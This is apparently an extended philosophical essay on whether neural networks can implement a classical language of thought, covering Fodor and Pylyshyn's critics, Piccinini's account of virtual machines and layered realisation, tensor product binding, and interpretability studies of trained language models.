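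Chater and Oaksford are less convincing when they say that Fodor and Pylyshyn give up autonomy whenever they explain variable behaviour by an interaction between rules and material. Fodor and Pylyshyn always regarded symbol processing as only one of several causes that jointly produce behaviour. A shaky hand can spoil a correct sum without being part of the theory of arithmetic. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also said that continuously varying quantities in the architecture might determine which rule a person applies. This influence would affect what the person thinks next, so it is harder to leave out of a theory of thinking.

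Spreading a symbol's code over many places also does not by itself explain the kinds of mistakes people make after brain damage. Chater and Oaksford point out that connectionist networks often use similar patterns for similar things, so a damaged pattern for one fruit may turn into the pattern for "apricot". This would explain why errors are often related in meaning to the right answer. If a memory assigned codes arbitrarily, damage would not make such errors especially likely, however widely each code was spread.

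This example supports their conclusion but not their description of connectionism. Classicists themselves count a level as cognitive if its states represent something, and here the explanation depends on what the patterns represent. The errors are therefore evidence about mental representations, and the network that produces them is more than a theory of implementation.

Chater and Oaksford also thought classicists should have to show in practice that one system could be fast and tolerate noise and damage. In 1990 they wrote that if anyone knew an obvious way to build such a system, people would already be running Prolog on it. The demand is reasonable, though it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

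### Does the argument rule out too much?

Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, claimed that the argument against networks leads to a false conclusion. The argument starts with networks in which each node stands for one thing, then extends its conclusion to networks that spread each representation over many nodes. Every network is one of these two kinds, so if the argument is sound, no network can have representations whose meaning depends on their parts. But everyone agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, which can have such representations.

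Fodor and Pylyshyn exempted networks that implement classical systems from their argument. Chalmers objected that nothing in the argument justifies the exception. He compared them to a scientist who claims to prove that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when someone mentions the Earth, says that it could not have arisen on any other planet.

The classicist can answer that Chalmers has mixed up two levels. The argument is about networks whose nodes, or groups of nodes, are the mental representations, and in which the only basic relation between representations is causal. In a network that implements a Turing machine, the symbols belong to the machine that the nodes make up. Similarly, a computer made of logic gates can store a sentence about John, although no gate stands for John or contains a symbol for him. Fodor and Pylyshyn said much the same when they denied only that a system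 could be both combinatorial and connectionist at the cognitive level.

This protects the argument from Chalmers's objection, but neurons are still relevant. The exception applies only to networks whose nodes are organised into a system with structured symbols, and whether neurons are organised that way is partly a question for neurophysiology. We can use the distinction between levels to work out what a classical brain would have to be like, but not to show that our brains are like that.

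Chalmers's other complaint, that the argument moves too quickly from single nodes to distributed representations, is harder to answer. Lormand finds this step in one sentence of a footnote. He takes the idea to be that we can replace each node in the diagram with a group of nodes, and that nothing guarantees one group will be present when another is.

As Lormand points out, this assumes that each representation has its own group of units, but in many networks the representations overlap. If the pattern 1100 over four units stands for one thought and 1010 over the same units stands for another, any network with the units for the first thought has the units for the second. That leaves the question of why a network that can produce one pattern can also produce the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn give no reason to think that connectionists can't answer it. The answer may require patterns with meaningful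 parts, but the argument as they stated it does not show this.

Chalmers adds that even a successful argument would cover only part of the mind. Structured thought matters to language and reasoning, but seems to matter less to perception, movement, categorisation and attention. He imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviourism. Conditioning is real, but a theory of the whole mind can explain it without becoming a form of behaviourism. Classicists also suggest that networks might explain some mental processes, but Chalmers thinks there are many more such processes than they do.

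### Some language of thought, or a familiar one

The argument also conflates whether a network implements a language of thought at all with whether it implements one that somebody had already described, such as one of the several dozen production systems, which are models built from if-then rules. Lormand separates these questions and thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns only the first. A network could therefore support the language of thought hypothesis while showing that every existing model of that language was wrong.

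The philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested in 1990 that a network could encode a sentence as a single pattern from which it can recover the words, without the words being literally parts of the pattern. Lormand compares such patterns to abbreviations. To save space, a clerk might file "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar" under a short code, but would have to expand the code to reason about the cup. If networks also have to recover the words before they can reason, they still use structured symbols. Chalmers trained a network that seems to transform encoded sentences without first recovering the words.

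Aydede argues that it doesn't matter for the language of thought whether the step is necessary. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires only structured representations and operations that respond to the structure. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later stipulated that the parts of a classical representation must be physically present whenever the whole representation is. Aydede regards this as a detail of implementation. He holds that a network that met the original conditions in another way would have a new kind of language of thought. He leaves open whether any network does so, because he thinks neither side has shown whether it is possible.

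Aydede's point helps classicism at step 5, since connectionists could not escape it merely by finding an unusual way to encode structure. But it weakens step 6. One system might find the verb in a sentence by unpacking the phrases one at a time, while another gets it from the whole pattern in a single operation. Both might be classical on Aydede's view, but only the first would take longer on sentences with more phrases to unpack. By Pylyshyn's test of complexity equivalence, they would be using different algorithms. A connectionist who showed that people work like the second system would have discovered something about how people think, even if Fodor was right that they think in a language.

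## Can one architecture realise another without a stored program?

The implementation argument commits classicists to an architecture in the brain that can process structured symbols. Neurons' signals are noisy and vary by degrees, but this doesn't rule out such an architecture. The voltage in a transistor also varies by degrees, and engineers build digital computers out of transistors. A classicist can therefore accept what neuroscientists report about neurons and still hold that large groups of them make up a classical machine.

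Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's essay made this objection, and he quotes both in the footnote on virtual machines. Reader 1 suggested that physical material implements one architecture, the kind cognitive neuroscientists study, which in turn implements another. According to Reader 1, this is what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant, since a connectionist network is an architecture, not a physical material.

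Reader 2 granted that neural activity is messy, graded and random. A classicist could still say that it realises "a virtual machine that is classical and digital". On this view, the activity of vast populations of neurons could be organised so that, at a higher level of description, its states match the discrete states of a Turing machine, even if single neurons are not logic gates.

### Piccinini's answer

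Piccinini gives both readers the same answer. He defines a virtual machine as something that a digital computer stores and executes, so only a system with a program-controlled classical architecture could host one. The readers therefore assume that the brain has such an architecture, which is what is in dispute.

If we accept the definition, the rest of the argument is sound, apart from a small doubt about whether stored items need numbered addresses. The readers' position is even weaker than Piccinini claims. Only a digital computer can execute a stored program, and Reader 2 has just granted that neurons are graded and noisy. Executing a stored program could not turn graded activity into digital symbols, because the program could not run until something else had made the neurons into a digital computer.

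The weak point is the definition of "virtual machine". Piccinini had some reason to apply it, since Reader 1 says that we see one architecture implement another "all the time in computers", and computers often do this by running a stored program. He also compares the readers' comments with Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about teaching students what a virtual machine is, but that remark does not depend on a stored machine. Neither reader mentions stored instructions, and Reader 2 explains the term as organised activity with the functional profile of a symbol processor. "Virtual machine" may be a poor name for this, but the proposal doesn't depend on the name.

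This exchange took place before Piccinini posted the essay to a preprint archive in October 2025. It had circulated privately since early that year. He explained that others had already cited it and were discussing it in unpublished manuscripts, and that he was writing a book on the subject. None of those manuscripts seems to have appeared in print by December 2026, so the two readers' comments remain the main published objection to his treatment of implementation.

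### Looser uses of "virtual machine"

Like Reader 2, the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses "virtual machine" for something other than a stored program. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he replaced the single stream of consciousness with "multiple drafts". In his summary of the theory, quoted in the blog post *A Pandemonium of Homunculi* (2003), specialist circuits work in parallel and produce fragments of narrative. Most fragments soon disappear, but a virtual machine promotes some of them to further roles, one after another. It works serially, like a von Neumann machine, although the brain is not wired to be serial.

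Dennett thought that people acquire much of this machine from their culture, as a set of habits. The summary does not require the brain to store a coded description of the machine and look up its instructions, so his proposal is closer to Reader 2's than to an interpreter running on a laptop. However, it does little to support classicists, because a serial machine need not be a classical one. Fragments of narrative could occur one at a time without having parts that any process responds to.

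Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher, used the term more broadly still. He and Ron Chrisley argued in 2003 that mental states are states of a virtual machine with many parts that run at the same time and affect one another. They stressed that events in such a machine really cause things. For example, when a spelling checker finds a mistake, this causes a red line to appear on the screen. Their claim is about causes at a higher level and leaves open how the lower level produces them.

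Dietrich (2000), in *Cognitive Science and the Mechanistic Forces of Darkness*, describes every computer as a hierarchy of virtual machines, and the mind as a similar hierarchy that supervenes on the brain. One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot change without some change in the second. Supervenience is too weak a condition to identify a machine. Dietrich mentions the patterns in a kaleidoscope, which depend entirely on the glass and mirrors but need no separate science to explain them.

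Dietrich's other example resembles the test that separated IBM's stored machines from its wired ones, which was to ask how someone would change them. He says that if a repair needs a soldering iron, the fault was not in the word processor. But if a symbol processor is made up of neurons connected in a particular way, it could be altered only by changing the neurons or their connections, so by the soldering test it would not be a virtual machine.

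### Gates that make up a memory

Computers also contain examples of realisation without a stored program. Two NOT gates can hold a binary digit if they are connected in a ring, so that each one's output is the other's input. When the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which keeps the first at 1. The opposite arrangement is equally stable. Neither gate could hold a digit by itself, because a gate's output depends only on its current input. The ring is a memory, but it contains no stored description of a memory.

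Engineers combine such rings with adders and other circuits to make a whole processor, as in IBM's Model 75, whose control is hard-wired. We can call this layered realisation, in which the organised activity of one architecture makes up a second, higher-level architecture. Executing a stored machine, the third sense of "implementation", cannot replace layered realisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the need for wired-in functions to a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that permits it. Achilles adds the rule as a premise, and the tortoise then demands another rule for using that one. A machine that could act only on written rules would never act, so some part of every stored-program computer has to work without them.

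Piccinini could treat layered realisation as the second sense of implementation, realising an architecture, applied twice, rather than as a fourth relation. He treats the arrangement of gates into processors and memory as the "logic design" of a single architecture, which relays or transistors realise. On this view, gates are parts of the processor, so there is no second architecture to explain.

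Reader 1's example is harder to describe in this way. A connectionist network consists of units, connection weights and activation levels, and one could build it from silicon or perhaps from neurons. If the network makes up a classical symbol processor, the network and the processor have different components and different states. The second sense relates an architecture to its physical material, but a description of the network is not a description of physical material. This seems a good enough reason to give the relation between network and processor its own name.

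With this name, classicists must still meet the demands of the second sense of implementation, realising an architecture. If neurons realise the lower architecture and are organised so that it makes up the higher one, they realise both. But a scientist would look for components made of patterns of activity, which need not have visible boundaries.

### What a classical machine has to store

Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a classical machine's whole program to be hard-wired. If they required a stored program, layered realisation would not help. The data structures, the symbols that the machine transforms, must still be explicit. A classical program that analyses English sentences has to represent the structure of each sentence explicitly, for instance by marking which words form the subject, but it need not contain a written grammar.

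Rumelhart and McClelland argued that newborns are unlikely to have elaborate symbol systems for interpreting explicit rules, and that prewired connections are a more plausible source of anything a baby knows at birth. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a classicist can give the same answer, because a classical machine can also have its rules in its wiring. One of their examples of a machine without a central controller is based on languages such as Smalltalk, in which a program consists of separate objects that send one another messages. Such a machine is classical if the structure of the messages affects what happens. Elsewhere, though, they admit that anyone who accepts structured representations will find it "practically irresistible" to add an executive that operates on them.

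The table compares a machine of this kind with a stored virtual machine.

| What Piccinini requires for a stored virtual machine | Does a hard-wired classical machine need it? |
|---|---|
| Digital encoding of instructions and data | Only for the data, if classical symbols have to be digital |
| Memory separate from the processors | Only in the moderate and strong versions of the Classical language of thought |
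| Digital addresses | No, if fixed connections bring each symbol to the right operation |
| A record of which location to use at each step | Not always, but the steps still have to happen in the right order |
| Control by stored instructions | No |

Layered realisation doesn't presuppose a program-controlled computer, so the charge of begging the question fails against it. But Piccinini points out that the weak version of the Classical language of thought is compatible with the brain being one enormous, undivided automaton, which explains little about thinking. A classicist who adds a separate digital memory to explain more must also add control components that keep track of what is stored where and what to fetch next, so even this moderate version is a demanding claim about the brain.

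### Digits made from graded parts

To be digital in Piccinini's sense, a higher-level machine needs a few types of state that it can reliably tell apart. Graded parts can provide them. For example, a unit's activity might take any value from −10 to 10. At each tick, its connection to itself doubles its activity, stopping at either limit. If it starts at 0.3, it goes through 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 to 10, and stays there. If it starts at −0.3, it ends at −10.

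If a disturbance pushes the unit from 10 down to 4, it returns to 10 in two ticks. Only a push past 0 would send it to the other end, so the unit holds one of two digits. If the connection multiplied by 1 instead of 2, the unit would stay at 4 after the same push, and it would be an analog memory that could hold any value in its range. The unit's activity is continuous in both cases, so the strength of the connection determines whether it stores a digit.

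Noisy parts can also realise an architecture if there are enough of them. Suppose each neuron in a group fires with a probability of 70% when the group represents 1 and 30% when it represents 0. A single neuron is wrong 30% of the time. If the neurons vary independently, the majority of 11 is wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about once in 77,000. Real neurons often vary together, and adding more of them then helps less.

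A reliable majority makes a group of neurons a digit only if the rest of the system responds just to whether most of them fired. If the next group responds more strongly when 90 fire than when 60 do, the exact number still matters, and a description in 1s and 0s leaves it out. The readers' proposal therefore requires groups of neurons to meet Anderson and Piccinini's condition that physical states carry no extra information about the computation.

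### Transitions that respect structure

A classical machine needs more than stable digits, because its operations also have to depend on how the symbols are put together. In the earlier example, "A and B" was written in three cells as 00 01 10, where 00 marks a conjunction, 01 stands for A and 10 for B. Six of the self-reinforcing units can hold this expression, two for each cell.

To get P from "P and Q" when both are single letters, we can connect the two units of the middle cell to two output units and let the signal through only if the first cell holds 00. With three letters there are nine conjunctions, including "A and A", and the same connections work for all of them. A network with one node for each conjunction would need nine separate connections. For longer expressions, the machine also has to find where P ends, which it could do by using more units to keep the count described earlier.

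This machine's data have parts, and the parts determine what happens, although the rule that takes "P and Q" to P is not written anywhere in the machine. It is classical by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, and its components are graded throughout. They also allow the parts to be hard to see. Adjacent symbols need not be neighbours in space, and a simple symbol need not occupy a smaller region than a complex one that contains it. In a brain, the six units might be six overlapping patterns across the same neurons, as long as other neurons could respond to each pattern separately.

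This shows only that such an organisation is possible. That is enough to rebut the claim that graded neurons cannot make up a digital machine, and it doesn't beg the question. But it gives no reason to think the brain is such a machine, since a brain that worked by patterns without meaningful parts would be equally possible.

### The regimentation that digits require

Piccinini answers the readers better in the main text of his essay than in the footnote. He accepts that almost any physical states, including the activity of groups of neurons, can be made into a digital code, but only with what he calls "careful regimentation". In an ordinary computer, engineers place the components precisely, synchronise them with accurate clocks, and add elaborate control systems to coordinate them. Piccinini finds no evidence of comparable arrangements in nervous systems. He accepts that neural activity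 makes up higher-level representations, but says that these are graded too.

This answer applies directly to layered realisation, does not depend on any definition of "virtual machine", and turns the dispute into a question about what brains are like. The self-reinforcing unit is a small example of regimentation. It works only if its feedback is strong enough and nothing reads its value before it reaches 10, for example while it is still at 2.4.

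However, Piccinini's list may be modelled too closely on ordinary computers. Engineers also build digital circuits without a central clock, in which each part signals to the next when its result is ready. Regimentation still takes extra hardware in these circuits, because the signals need wiring, but finding no clock in the brain would not show that the brain lacks digits. A digital machine also does not need precisely placed components if it can adjust its own connections until they work. It does need some process that restores its states after a disturbance, and some way of making other parts wait until a state has settled.

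Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that networks are often "an awkward way to implement Classical machines". This awkwardness doesn't rule out such an implementation, but it is a reason not to expect evolution to have built one unless the benefits were large.

Piccinini allows one possible exception to his view. He says some neural systems may approximate digital computation at a coarse level when people follow spoken instructions from memory. Someone working through long division from memory might be an example. But a classicist needs more than this, because classicism is supposed to explain everyday thinking in animals and young children as well as deliberate rule-following by adults.

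### Realising or approximating

A system can also behave much like a classical machine without realising one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) proposes this for human thought. People's behaviour may fit a symbolic system because that system correctly describes the problem they are solving, while mechanisms more like neural networks approximate its solutions extremely well. The symbolic system would then describe thought at the level of function, and we should not expect to find its symbols and operations in the brain.

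A similar ambiguity affects models of a "probabilistic language of thought", which combine structured symbols with Bayesian inference, a method of revising probabilities in light of evidence. Exact Bayesian inference would take more computing resources than a brain has, so supporters say that brains approximate it. Piccinini points out that a brain could do this either by taking short cuts in processing symbols, which would support classicism, or without using digital symbols at all, which would not support it.

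Mistakes may help distinguish a network that realises a classical architecture from one that only approximates it. Suppose a network correctly infers "A" from "A and B" in 99 cases out of 100. If the failures are scattered at random, a classicist can attribute them to noise in the material, as Fodor and Pylyshyn do for much of the variation in human behaviour. If the network fails mainly on combinations of letters that it has rarely encountered, its operation seems to depend on more than the form of the expression. This would not be conclusive, because a classical machine might also be slower or less reliable at retrieving unfamiliar symbols. But the classicist would have to identify the part responsible for the failures, and could not call every departure from the rules an accident of implementation.

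### Looking for a hidden architecture

Another anonymous reader told Piccinini that a classical architecture might be hidden in the brain at a level neuroscientists do not yet understand. The reader cited a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They damaged parts of it, analysed the activity of its transistors as if they were neurons, and looked for parts whose activity was correlated. These methods did not reveal how the processor was organised, although its design was fully known.

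Piccinini replied that in 2010 an earlier team had worked out the chip's activity transistor by transistor, using methods similar to those for mapping the connections between neurons. He concluded that scientists can find a classical architecture with patience and strong enough methods. He added that anyone who says one is hidden in the brain still has to produce evidence.

The 2010 work is less encouraging than he suggests, because the 6502 has only a few thousand transistors and its engineers had documented what the chip was meant to do, whereas nobody has such a document for the brain. Even so, the classicist's position is weak if the only reason for believing in a higher-level machine is that existing methods might have missed it. Those methods might also have missed many other architectures, including ones that would make classicism false.

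## Artificial neural networks that carry out symbolic procedures

Artificial neural networks are good test cases for the three senses of "implementation" because their builders can look up every unit and connection, whereas neuroscientists have to discover how a brain is organised. Engineers designed some networks to process symbols, and others learned to do something similar.

### Networks designed to hold symbols

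*Symbols Among the Neurons* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1985), published three years before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, describes a network that works as a production system, applying if-then rules to a store of facts. One rule might be "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". To apply it, the system has to find two facts that fit the pattern, such as "Ann is a parent of Bob" and "Bob is a parent of Carl". It also has to keep track of x being Ann and z being Carl until it has stored the conclusion.

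An ordinary computer matches rules and binds variables by comparing the contents of memory cells and copying them. Touretzky and Hinton's network has no such cells, because each symbol is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit helps to represent many symbols. Its units carry out matching and binding collectively. In a longer 1988 paper, Touretzky and Hinton compared explicit rules of this kind with deliberate human reasoning. Someone who learns "i before e except after c" knows which rule they are applying and cannot apply many rules at once, though they may search for the right one in parallel.

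Touretzky's later network BoltzCONS stores lists and trees. In the programming language Lisp, a list consists of "cons cells", each of which holds one item and points to the rest of the list. *BoltsCONS* (the title spells the name with an s) describes how the network encodes each cell as a triple of symbols. The list A, B, C could become (p, A, q), (q, B, r) and (r, C, end). To find the second item, the network retrieves the triple that begins with p, takes q from its last place, and retrieves the triple that begins with q, which contains B.

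Touretzky and Derthick (1987) explain in *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* that a symbol in Lisp is "mobile" because a program can copy its address to wherever it needs the symbol. But if a symbol in a network is identical to the activity of certain units, it can't appear anywhere else. BoltzCONS avoids this problem because the same symbol can occur in different triples.

These networks are examples of layered realisation, because the activity of their units makes up a second architecture, which has a memory for symbol structures and runs symbolic algorithms on them. The third sense, executing a stored virtual machine, fits less well. BoltzCONS finds a cell by its contents rather than by a numbered address, and Touretzky treats this associative retrieval as an important difference from von Neumann computers. A network with its rules in its connections would be hard-wired, but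 one that kept its rules in such a memory and fetched them one at a time would be executing a program, if "address" covers any reliable way of finding a stored item.

Classicists can welcome both designs, because they implement symbolic processing in networks, which is the role Fodor and Pylyshyn offered connectionists. Touretzky was willing to accept that role. He suggested in *Issues in Symbol Processing* (1987) that progress might require "reimplementation rather than rejection of the symbolic level". But he considered it an open question whether the brain actually uses trees. He wanted to show that networks could represent them because connectionism would have looked implausible otherwise.

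### Binding John and Mary

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general method in the late 1980s. He called the parts of a structure "fillers" and their positions "roles", and represented each as a vector, a list of numbers that a group of units can hold as levels of activity. For example, John could be (1, 2), Mary (3, 0), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1).

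Adding the vectors for John and Mary gives (4, 2) regardless of who loves whom. Smolensky's method first binds each filler to its role with a tensor product (also called an outer product when there are two vectors), which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. John as lover gives a grid whose top row is 1 × (1, 1) and whose bottom row is 2 × (1, 1). The sum of the grids for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole thought.

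| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as lover | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| John as loved | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4, 2 | 2, −2 |

To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we take the dot product of each row with the lover vector. The top row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The result, (2, 4), is twice John's vector because the dot product of the lover vector with itself is 2, so we halve it to get John, (1, 2). The same procedure with the loved vector gives (6, 0), which we halve to get Mary.

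Mary's contribution to the search for the lover cancels because the dot product of the two role vectors is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two numbers per role allow only two independent roles, so a third role for the verb would require three numbers per role.

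Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, describes a network that binds fillers to roles. One group of units holds a filler and another holds a role. Junctions between them multiply the two and pass the products to a third group, the binding units, which add each new product to what they already hold. The network can also find which role a given filler has. A filler can itself be a bound structure, such as the thought of loving Jill, though each level of nesting needs more units.

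### Do the parts do any work?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin attacked this proposal in 1990. On their view, the parts of a classical representation are present whenever the whole is, as "John" is present in "John loves Mary". But the grid with rows 4, −2 and 2, 2 does not contain the vector (1, 2) as a row or a column. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that such implicit structure cannot support operations that depend on structure, because parts that are not present cannot cause anything.

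They also objected that a vector can be taken apart in more than one way. The same grid is the sum of (4, 2) bound to a role (1, 0) and (−2, 2) bound to a role (0, 1), and neither filler is John or Mary. Guarini replies that one could also divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system divides it at the spaces because someone wired it to, and the wiring of a tensor product network can likewise determine how its vectors are divided.

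This seems right, and it partly answers the causal objection. In the example, an output unit that adds together half of each number in the top row gives the first number of whoever is the lover. The output changes to match if Mary replaces John as the lover, but stays the same if somebody else replaces Mary as the loved one. The network therefore responds to who the lover is, although no unit or row holds the lover separately.

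The network also nearly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 definition of a classical system, because "bind the first name to lover, bind the second to loved, and add" joins the parts of every such thought in the same way, and the network responds to that structure. Tensor products don't meet the later requirement that the parts be physically present, which Aydede considers a detail of implementation. Smolensky found a new way to realise a language of thought if Aydede is right, but a rival to it if Fodor and McLaughlin are.

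Their remaining objection concerns systematicity, the fact that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but objected that connectionist architecture also allows a network that can represent the first thought if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that this is true of connectionist networks in general but not of tensor product networks, in which the same multiplication and addition work for any filler in any role. This answer depends on assuming that every name can fill both roles, but classicists need a similar assumption about names and verbs.

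Guarini reports Smolensky's reply that such networks have a "split-level" architecture. In a classical computer that is working properly, the symbolic description gives a complete and precise account of what happens next. In Smolensky's networks, only the description of individual units does this, and the symbolic description is incomplete or imprecise even when every unit is in perfect physical order. Fodor and McLaughlin responded that lower-level descriptions are often more precise, and that chemistry would still be legitimate if it turned out not to reduce to quantum mechanics. Guarini agrees but thinks they missed the point, which is that a network implements a classical system if and only if the symbolic account of it is complete.

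The John and Mary example has no such split, because we can describe everything it does in terms of names and roles, without mentioning units. Guarini limits the split-level claim to nonlinear networks, in which a unit's response is not proportional to its input. Most interesting networks are nonlinear, but we have to measure how far each one departs from its symbolic description.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

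Classicists could still say that a network has to recover the parts of a sentence before it can use them, and that it would then be following a classical procedure. Chalmers designed his 1990 experiment to test this. He used active sentences like "John loves Michael" and their passive versions, like "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 of each.

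He first trained an encoder of a kind devised by Jordan Pollack. Each word was a pattern over 13 units, so three words filled 39. The encoder had 39 input units, 13 middle units and 39 output units, and it learned to reproduce its input as its output. The activity of the 13 middle units then served as a compressed code for the three words. Encoding a passive sentence took three rounds. The encoder compressed "is love" and "by John" separately, each with an empty third place, and then combined the two codes with "Michael" into a single 13-unit code. It could decode all 250 sentences correctly.

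A second network, with three layers of 13 units, learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive version. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs of sentences chosen at random and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. A network trained in the opposite direction also got every new sentence right.

Chalmers concluded that a network can respond to structure without first extracting the parts, as a classical algorithm must. The perfect scores came from a narrow test. The encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, so only the transformation had to generalise, and every sentence had one of two fixed forms. The middle layer of the second network might also separate the words in some compressed way that its score does not measure.

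Pylyshyn's test of complexity equivalence would not distinguish the two procedures here either. A classical algorithm that takes out three words, adds "is" and "by" and rebuilds the sentence needs the same number of steps for each of these sentences, and the test counts any fixed series of steps as one step. Showing a difference would require sentences that vary in length or depth of nesting. The experiment is therefore a good reply to the claim that structure must be explicit before anything can use it. It presents a possible rival to classical processing in the first sense of "implementation", a different algorithm for the same function, but does not show that this algorithm works for language in general.

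### Computing with assemblies of neurons

A network can also be a model of how neurons might support symbols. In 2020 Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues published the assembly calculus, an idealised model whose basic operations apply to neural assemblies, which are groups of neurons that fire together and can set off other groups. According to Piccinini, the result demonstrates that networks of spiking neurons could, in principle, carry out Turing-complete computation by manipulating assemblies. A Turing-complete system can compute anything that a universal Turing machine can, given enough memory.

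This is layered realisation again, with assemblies as the components of the higher architecture. It helps classicists answer the claim that neurons could not possibly support digital computation, though it doesn't show that they do. Piccinini objects that many of the mechanisms in models of this sort, such as their large-scale patterns of connection, match no known neural circuit. Computing power is also weak evidence about the kind of processing a system does, since a Turing-complete system can run a program that manipulates sentences or simulate a connectionist network that contains none.

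### What runs a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the model runs, a digital computer keeps the network's connection strengths in addressed memory and follows stored instructions to multiply and add them. The computer therefore implements the network in the third sense, by executing it as a virtual machine.

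The fact that a neural network runs on a digital computer does not support classicism, because a computer can run any network in the same way, including one that processes no symbols. We also cannot tell from the computer's program whether the network carries out a symbolic procedure, since the program performs the same kinds of multiplication whether the model is doing arithmetic or writing a poem. A classical machine inside the network would have to consist of patterns in the network's activity.

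A second possible case of the third sense is a language model that is given a program as its text. Most language models are transformers, in which the vector for one token can draw on the vectors for other tokens. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* compares this to a computer looking things up in memory, since information at one position can direct the model to another. A model that works out what a few lines of Python will return has the instructions in digital form, as tokens, and a way to find them. It might carry out the lines one by one or reach the answer by some other route, and a correct answer does not show which.

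### Looking for roles and fillers in trained networks

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether trained networks learn tensor product representations without being designed to. They started with a guess about the roles, such as each letter's position in a list. They then fitted a formula that binds fillers to roles and adds the results, to match the network's vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

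They first applied this to small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, each of the ten networks still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. When the formula ignored order, the networks failed. The method's success is not just due to having many adjustable numbers, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had 21. When the networks had learned to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order, the formula without order worked well.

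The main test used GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI whose connection strengths are public. The model did arithmetic, syllogisms and short Python programs, and changed sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for every varying input token in all 25 layers. With roles suited to the task, such as "adjective that describes the object", the average drop in accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points.

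They also changed one part of a representation at a time by subtracting the vector for one filler in its role and adding the vector for another filler in the same role. The model should then behave as if its input had contained the second filler instead of the first.

| Edit to the model's vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace a number: −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
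| Move an adjective from the object to the subject, as when "the polite tourists" become "the tourists" and "the economists" become "the polite economists" | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the sailor" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. In tests on passive and present-tense sentences, edits that followed the grammatical structure succeeded, while those that followed only word order mostly failed.

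These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's causal objection. Moving "polite" changes every number in the vectors, so one cannot point to a few of those numbers as the adjective. Yet the change has the same effect on the output as moving the word would. That seems enough for a constituent to count as having causal power.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the roles themselves and may have missed others. They do not claim that the model computes tensor products, and they leave open how it builds these vectors and how its later layers use them. To check that the model does not simply have an unrelated vector for each combination of word and position, they withheld certain combinations while fitting the formula. It still predicted the model's vectors for those combinations far better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

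McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without exactly becoming them, so they do not conclude that the networks implement symbol systems. Their most striking evidence comes from the vector that a model produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the whole sentence from this vector. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% from the formula's cleaner vectors. They infer that the model contains the structure in a noisy form. The inference is plausible, but because a separate network reconstructed the sentences, the result does not show that the noise affects GPT-OSS's own answers.

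This result is mixed for classicism. It supports the claim that structured representations are useful even to systems that start without them. But if the symbolic description is only approximately true, the network is not a classical machine in the sense that a laptop is. It is hard to tell whether the network realises a classical architecture imperfectly or only approximates its behaviour, because nobody has yet identified the components that would do the classical processing.

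### Systematic behaviour, produced or explained

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a neural network could be as systematic as people. Each training task used a new, small invented language, so the network had to learn how to work out a language's rules from a few examples. It might see that "fep" means a red disc, "dax" a blue one, and "dax blicket" three blue discs, and then have to translate "fep blicket".

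Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new phrases in the language from Lake and Baroni's own test and tried every way of pairing words with colours. The network was right for every pairing on 51 phrases, for some pairings on 24, and for none on 25. On one phrase it was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green but 16% of the time when it was yellow. The colour would not affect a system that worked only on the form of the phrase.

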